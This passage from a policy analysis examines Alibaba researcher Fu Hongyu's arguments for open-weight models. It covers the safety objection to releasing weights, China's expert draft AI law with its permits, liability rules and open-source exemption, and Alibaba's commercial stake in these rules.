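Fu's case for open models was mainly economic. A small company can download a model and adapt it to a narrow task for much less than training one from scratch would cost. He pointed to the many adapted models on Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope, sites where developers share models. He told 红星新闻 that a company that does well in one area can quickly become a star and break large companies' technological monopoly (*阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇：发挥AI文创优势*, 2026).

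Open models already let organisations build on work they could not have afforded to do themselves. In Malaysia, for example, the company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure based on Chinese chips and open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Yao. It is less clear that open models break monopolies. A small company that uses them still needs computing power, often from a large cloud provider, and depends on a large developer to release the next model. Fu himself said that competition would depend on how well companies coordinate computing infrastructure, models and applications, which favours those that own all three.

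The main objection to releasing a model's weights concerns safety. When a company offers a model only through its own service, it can block a dangerous request, suspend an account or correct the model for everyone. After it releases the weights, it can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. Users can also undo a copy's tendency to refuse harmful requests by training it further on a fairly small set of examples. Rules for public services do little to constrain someone who runs such a copy in private.

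If regulators hold the service provider responsible and the developer of the model disclaims liability, a small company may have to answer for flaws in a model that it did not train. Alibaba Cloud disclaims liability for some of its open models in its *AIGC模型开源特别条款*. The company promises to try to make the models safe by screening training data and other technical means, but it doesn't guarantee their safety or accept liability for their output. It may also withdraw a model at any time, which would stop new downloads from Alibaba but leave existing copies in use. These terms cover models released for study and non-commercial use, so they don't govern every product that a small company might build, but the same problem could arise under a commercial licence.

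It is unclear whether AliResearch has directly answered the objection about recall. Fu's argument about cyber defence is a partial reply, since defenders can study open models, adapt them and run them on their own systems. But attackers can do the same, and the argument doesn't apply well to harms such as fraud or deepfakes, where the victim has no software to patch.

Agile governance relies on learning from mistakes and correcting them, so it is weakest when a developer releases a model's weights. Regulators would do better to require testing of the most capable models before release, including tests of what they can do with their safeguards removed. That would fit Fu's call for protection from data to deployment, but it would place more of the burden on model developers, including Alibaba.

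## How do its proposals reach Chinese rule-makers, and whose interests do they serve?

AliResearch has good access to the people who shape China's AI rules, but nobody has shown that any particular rule came from it. Its clearest link to legislation is Fu Hongyu's part in the expert draft of the AI Law, which China had not adopted by mid-2026. The draft would reduce the liability of companies that publish open models, which would suit Alibaba. The draft's first version also contained permits and fines that could have cost the company a great deal.

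### Access to rule-makers

Fu's university work is probably the institute's best route to officials. Alibaba wrote its draft on global AI governance with a Tsinghua institute, and Fu's Tsinghua post and state-funded projects let him take part in policy debates as a scholar as well as a company employee. But the government doesn't have to follow the advice of the research it funds.

Standards bodies offer a more practical route. In China, a company that follows a recommended technical standard may be presumed to have complied with the law, according to *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The people who write a standard therefore help decide what counts as compliance. By September 2025 China had issued 30 national AI standards and was working on another 84, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Alibaba worked with a state standards institute on a white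 paper in 2023, but a white paper isn't a standard, and it is not established that AliResearch drafted any of the 30.

Alibaba as a company, rather than AliResearch, has most of the access in official forums. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, chaired the World Internet Conference's AI committee in November 2025 (China Daily, 2025), though he also directs Zhejiang Lab. Alibaba Group belongs to another of the conference's AI groups, which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge lead jointly (China Daily, 2025).

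Gao reported in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* that Alibaba Cloud and Huawei were among the companies that initiated an AI security committee at the association. The committee started with 58 member organisations, so membership is weak evidence of influence. It is also unclear whether AliResearch prepared what Alibaba said in any of these places.

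### Which draft did Fu help to write?

Two groups of Chinese experts have published competing proposals for an AI law, with easily confused titles. HKU calls Fu a co-author of the "expert suggestion draft". That is the label of the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, whose lead author is Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. The record for its third version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues), lists "FU, Hongyu" among 30 authors. It gives no affiliations, but the name and the matching label make it almost certain that this is Alibaba's Fu. The names after Zhou's are in roughly alphabetical order, so their order doesn't show how much Fu wrote.

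The competing proposal is the Scholars' Draft of March 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Six university academics and an engineer from a state research academy wrote it, and Fu was not one of them.

Zhou's group published version 1.0 of the expert draft on 15 August 2023, a revision that September, version 2.0 on 16 April 2024 and version 3.0 on 28 June 2025. Fu may have joined at any point. The drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The company's identity is not established, but if it was Alibaba, Fu was probably involved by then.

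Working on such a draft gives an author access to people who advise the government, which is valuable even if the government ignores the text.

### Permits, duties and liability

The first version is the easiest to examine because DigiChina translated it into English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The draft would create a national AI office to keep a "negative list" of products and services that could do serious harm if attacked or misused. A company would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the list. The company would have to be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge, employ specialists in safety and human supervision, and have an emergency plan. The office would normally decide within 45 days of accepting an application. Providers of anything not on the list would only have to file information with the government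 within ten working days of launch.

All developers and providers would have to test security before release and keep records that let investigators trace an accident. If a developer traced a problem to the development stage, it would have to warn the other companies using its system and suspend the product until it had fixed the problem. Providers would also audit their systems at least every two years.

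The draft would place extra duties on companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build services. They would have to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. They would also have to set fair terms for the companies that use their models. If one of those companies seriously broke the law, the developer would have to act, for example by cutting off service, which the publisher of an open-weight model couldn't do.

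Under the draft, a company that neglected its duties and whose AI harmed someone would have to pay compensation unless it could prove it was not at fault. This helps victims, who can rarely see how a system works. For serious violations, the AI office could fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 4% of its previous year's revenue. The market regulator used the same percentage when it fined Alibaba in 2021.

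Later versions added more help for industry. Version 2.0 introduced tax benefits for companies that invest in safety, according to Wang and colleagues. In *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the law firm Akin Gump noted that version 2.0 also clearly separated permits from simple registration to avoid overburdening the industry. Version 3.0 kept the negative list, the duties of developers and providers, and the penalties. It added protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI. It is unclear whether the outside supervisory body and the 4% fine remained.

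Wang and colleagues describe the expert draft as the more centralised and precautionary of the two proposals. The Scholars' Draft has no negative list and would presume fault only for "critical" AI, such as systems that affect infrastructure or individual rights. This comparison is not independent, because all five of the people who wrote it are also on the list of names for version 3.0. But the two drafts do differ over permits, and Fu put his name to the one that looks stricter for a company like Alibaba.

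### The exemption for open models

The provisions on open models are much friendlier to Alibaba. Version 3.0 would exempt from legal liability anyone who gives away code modules for AI development, provided they clearly disclose what the modules do and their risks. But if someone publishes a whole AI system, their liability "may be mitigated or waived" only if the system is free and open-source and they have adopted safety measures and a compliance framework that meets national standards, according to the text quoted in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (2026).

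If a small company downloads a free model, builds a medical assistant on it and gives a patient harmful advice, the company would still be responsible for its service. The model's developer could ask for reduced liability by showing that it had followed the standards. A large company with lawyers and safety staff could do this more easily than a lone programmer. The exemption applies only to AI provided free of charge, so it would probably not cover the same model when the developer sells access to it.

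Version 3.0 also defines open-source AI. The publisher must release the model's weights, but how much it must disclose about the training data depends on the system's "technical characteristics". *Perspectives for Open Source AI* notes that critics might find this vague, and that the draft doesn't settle how far a court could reduce liability. The vagueness would help a company that wants to publish its weights and keep most of its training data private.

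Version 2.0 already contained the exemption in April 2024, more than a year before the earliest dated record of Fu as an author, so it would be wrong to credit Fu with it. The idea of favouring open models also has support outside Alibaba. The Scholars' Draft, none of whose drafters worked for Alibaba, would also direct the state to support open-source communities and, under certain conditions, let developers train on copyrighted material without permission or payment.

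### Where the AI law stands

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans as a bill it meant to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The Standing Committee's own 2024 plan listed only preparatory work on AI's "healthy development". The government's draft is separate from the expert draft and, according to Akin Gump, was not public in April 2024.

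In a 2024 journal forum, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, Zhou Hui and six of the seven people who wrote the Scholars' Draft discussed whether China needed an AI law and what form it should take. The editors wrote that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute.

*Perspectives for Open Source AI*, which draws on sources up to June 2026, still discusses what would happen if China adopted the expert draft. It is unclear how far the government's own draft had progressed by late 2026. In the meantime, China regulates AI through narrower measures, such as rules on generative AI services and on labelling.

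The expert draft could still matter. Wang and colleagues point out that experts substantially influenced China's Personal Information Protection Law. But if a future law protected open models, that wouldn't prove lawmakers had listened to Fu. China's current rules already contain exemptions for open-source releases and research, according to a Tongji University-led study described in Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025).

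### Fu's role on the ethics committee

Fu also leads the research group of Alibaba's Science and Technology Ethics Committee. This committee is separate from the AI technology committee that Alibaba created in April 2026 under its chief executive, Wu Yongming (Caixin, *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee*, 2026). Chinese measures on AI ethics call for a company's ethics committee to have its own staff, office space and money, to work independently, and to include experts in technology, ethics and law. It is unclear whether Alibaba's ethics committee can stop a product.

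Fu therefore studies both what Alibaba should require of itself and what the state should require of Alibaba. Someone who sees how engineers test and correct a model is more likely to propose rules that engineers can follow. But if Fu's ethics work showed that a safeguard was effective but expensive, Alibaba would have a reason not to want it made compulsory. There is no evidence that Fu has held back such a finding, but outsiders have no good way to check because both jobs are inside the same company.

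### Alibaba's commercial stake

Alibaba has a lot to gain from rules that favour open models. By April 2026 it had released more than 400 under the Qwen name. Developers had made over 200,000 derivative models, and total downloads had passed 1 billion, according to 勃潺 (2026), in *斯坦福报告:阿里位列2025年AI贡献榜第三名*.

Alibaba gives these models away, but Alibaba Cloud can rent out the computers that run them. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* notes that free release also brings faster commercialisation and worldwide recognition. However, many Chinese companies choose open models to avoid sharing sensitive data with a supplier, and those that run Qwen on their own machines may pay Alibaba nothing.

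AliResearch's staff are sometimes involved in this business. *Junfeng Dai*, a speaker profile from the American technology trade show CES, describes Dai as a senior expert in AI industry research at Alibaba's research institute who represents the community of ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site.

Fu's main positions fit these interests fairly well. Support for open models helps spread Qwen. Agile governance gives companies repeated chances to comment as regulators revise the rules. The case for regulating services fits less clearly, because Alibaba sells AI services as well as publishing models, and would have to obey the rules for both.

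None of this makes the positions wrong. Regulators need people who know how models and cloud services work, and small companies benefit from free models. The Scholars' Draft shows that experts with no known tie to Alibaba reached similar views on open source. The greater danger is that an in-house institute can argue honestly but still give most of its attention to the arguments that help its owner. In his known remarks on open models, for example, Fu focused on small companies and cyber defence rather than the difficulty of recalling a model after release.

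No known position of AliResearch, or of Fu alone, would clearly cost Alibaba a lot of money. The closest is the expert draft, which Fu co-wrote and which includes permits, duties and penalties. This is only weak evidence of independence, because he was one of 30 authors and may have had no part in those provisions. Strict permits could even help Alibaba, which can afford specialists and paperwork that a small competitor can't. It would be much stronger evidence if AliResearch publicly supported an outside body with the power to inspect Qwen models before release.
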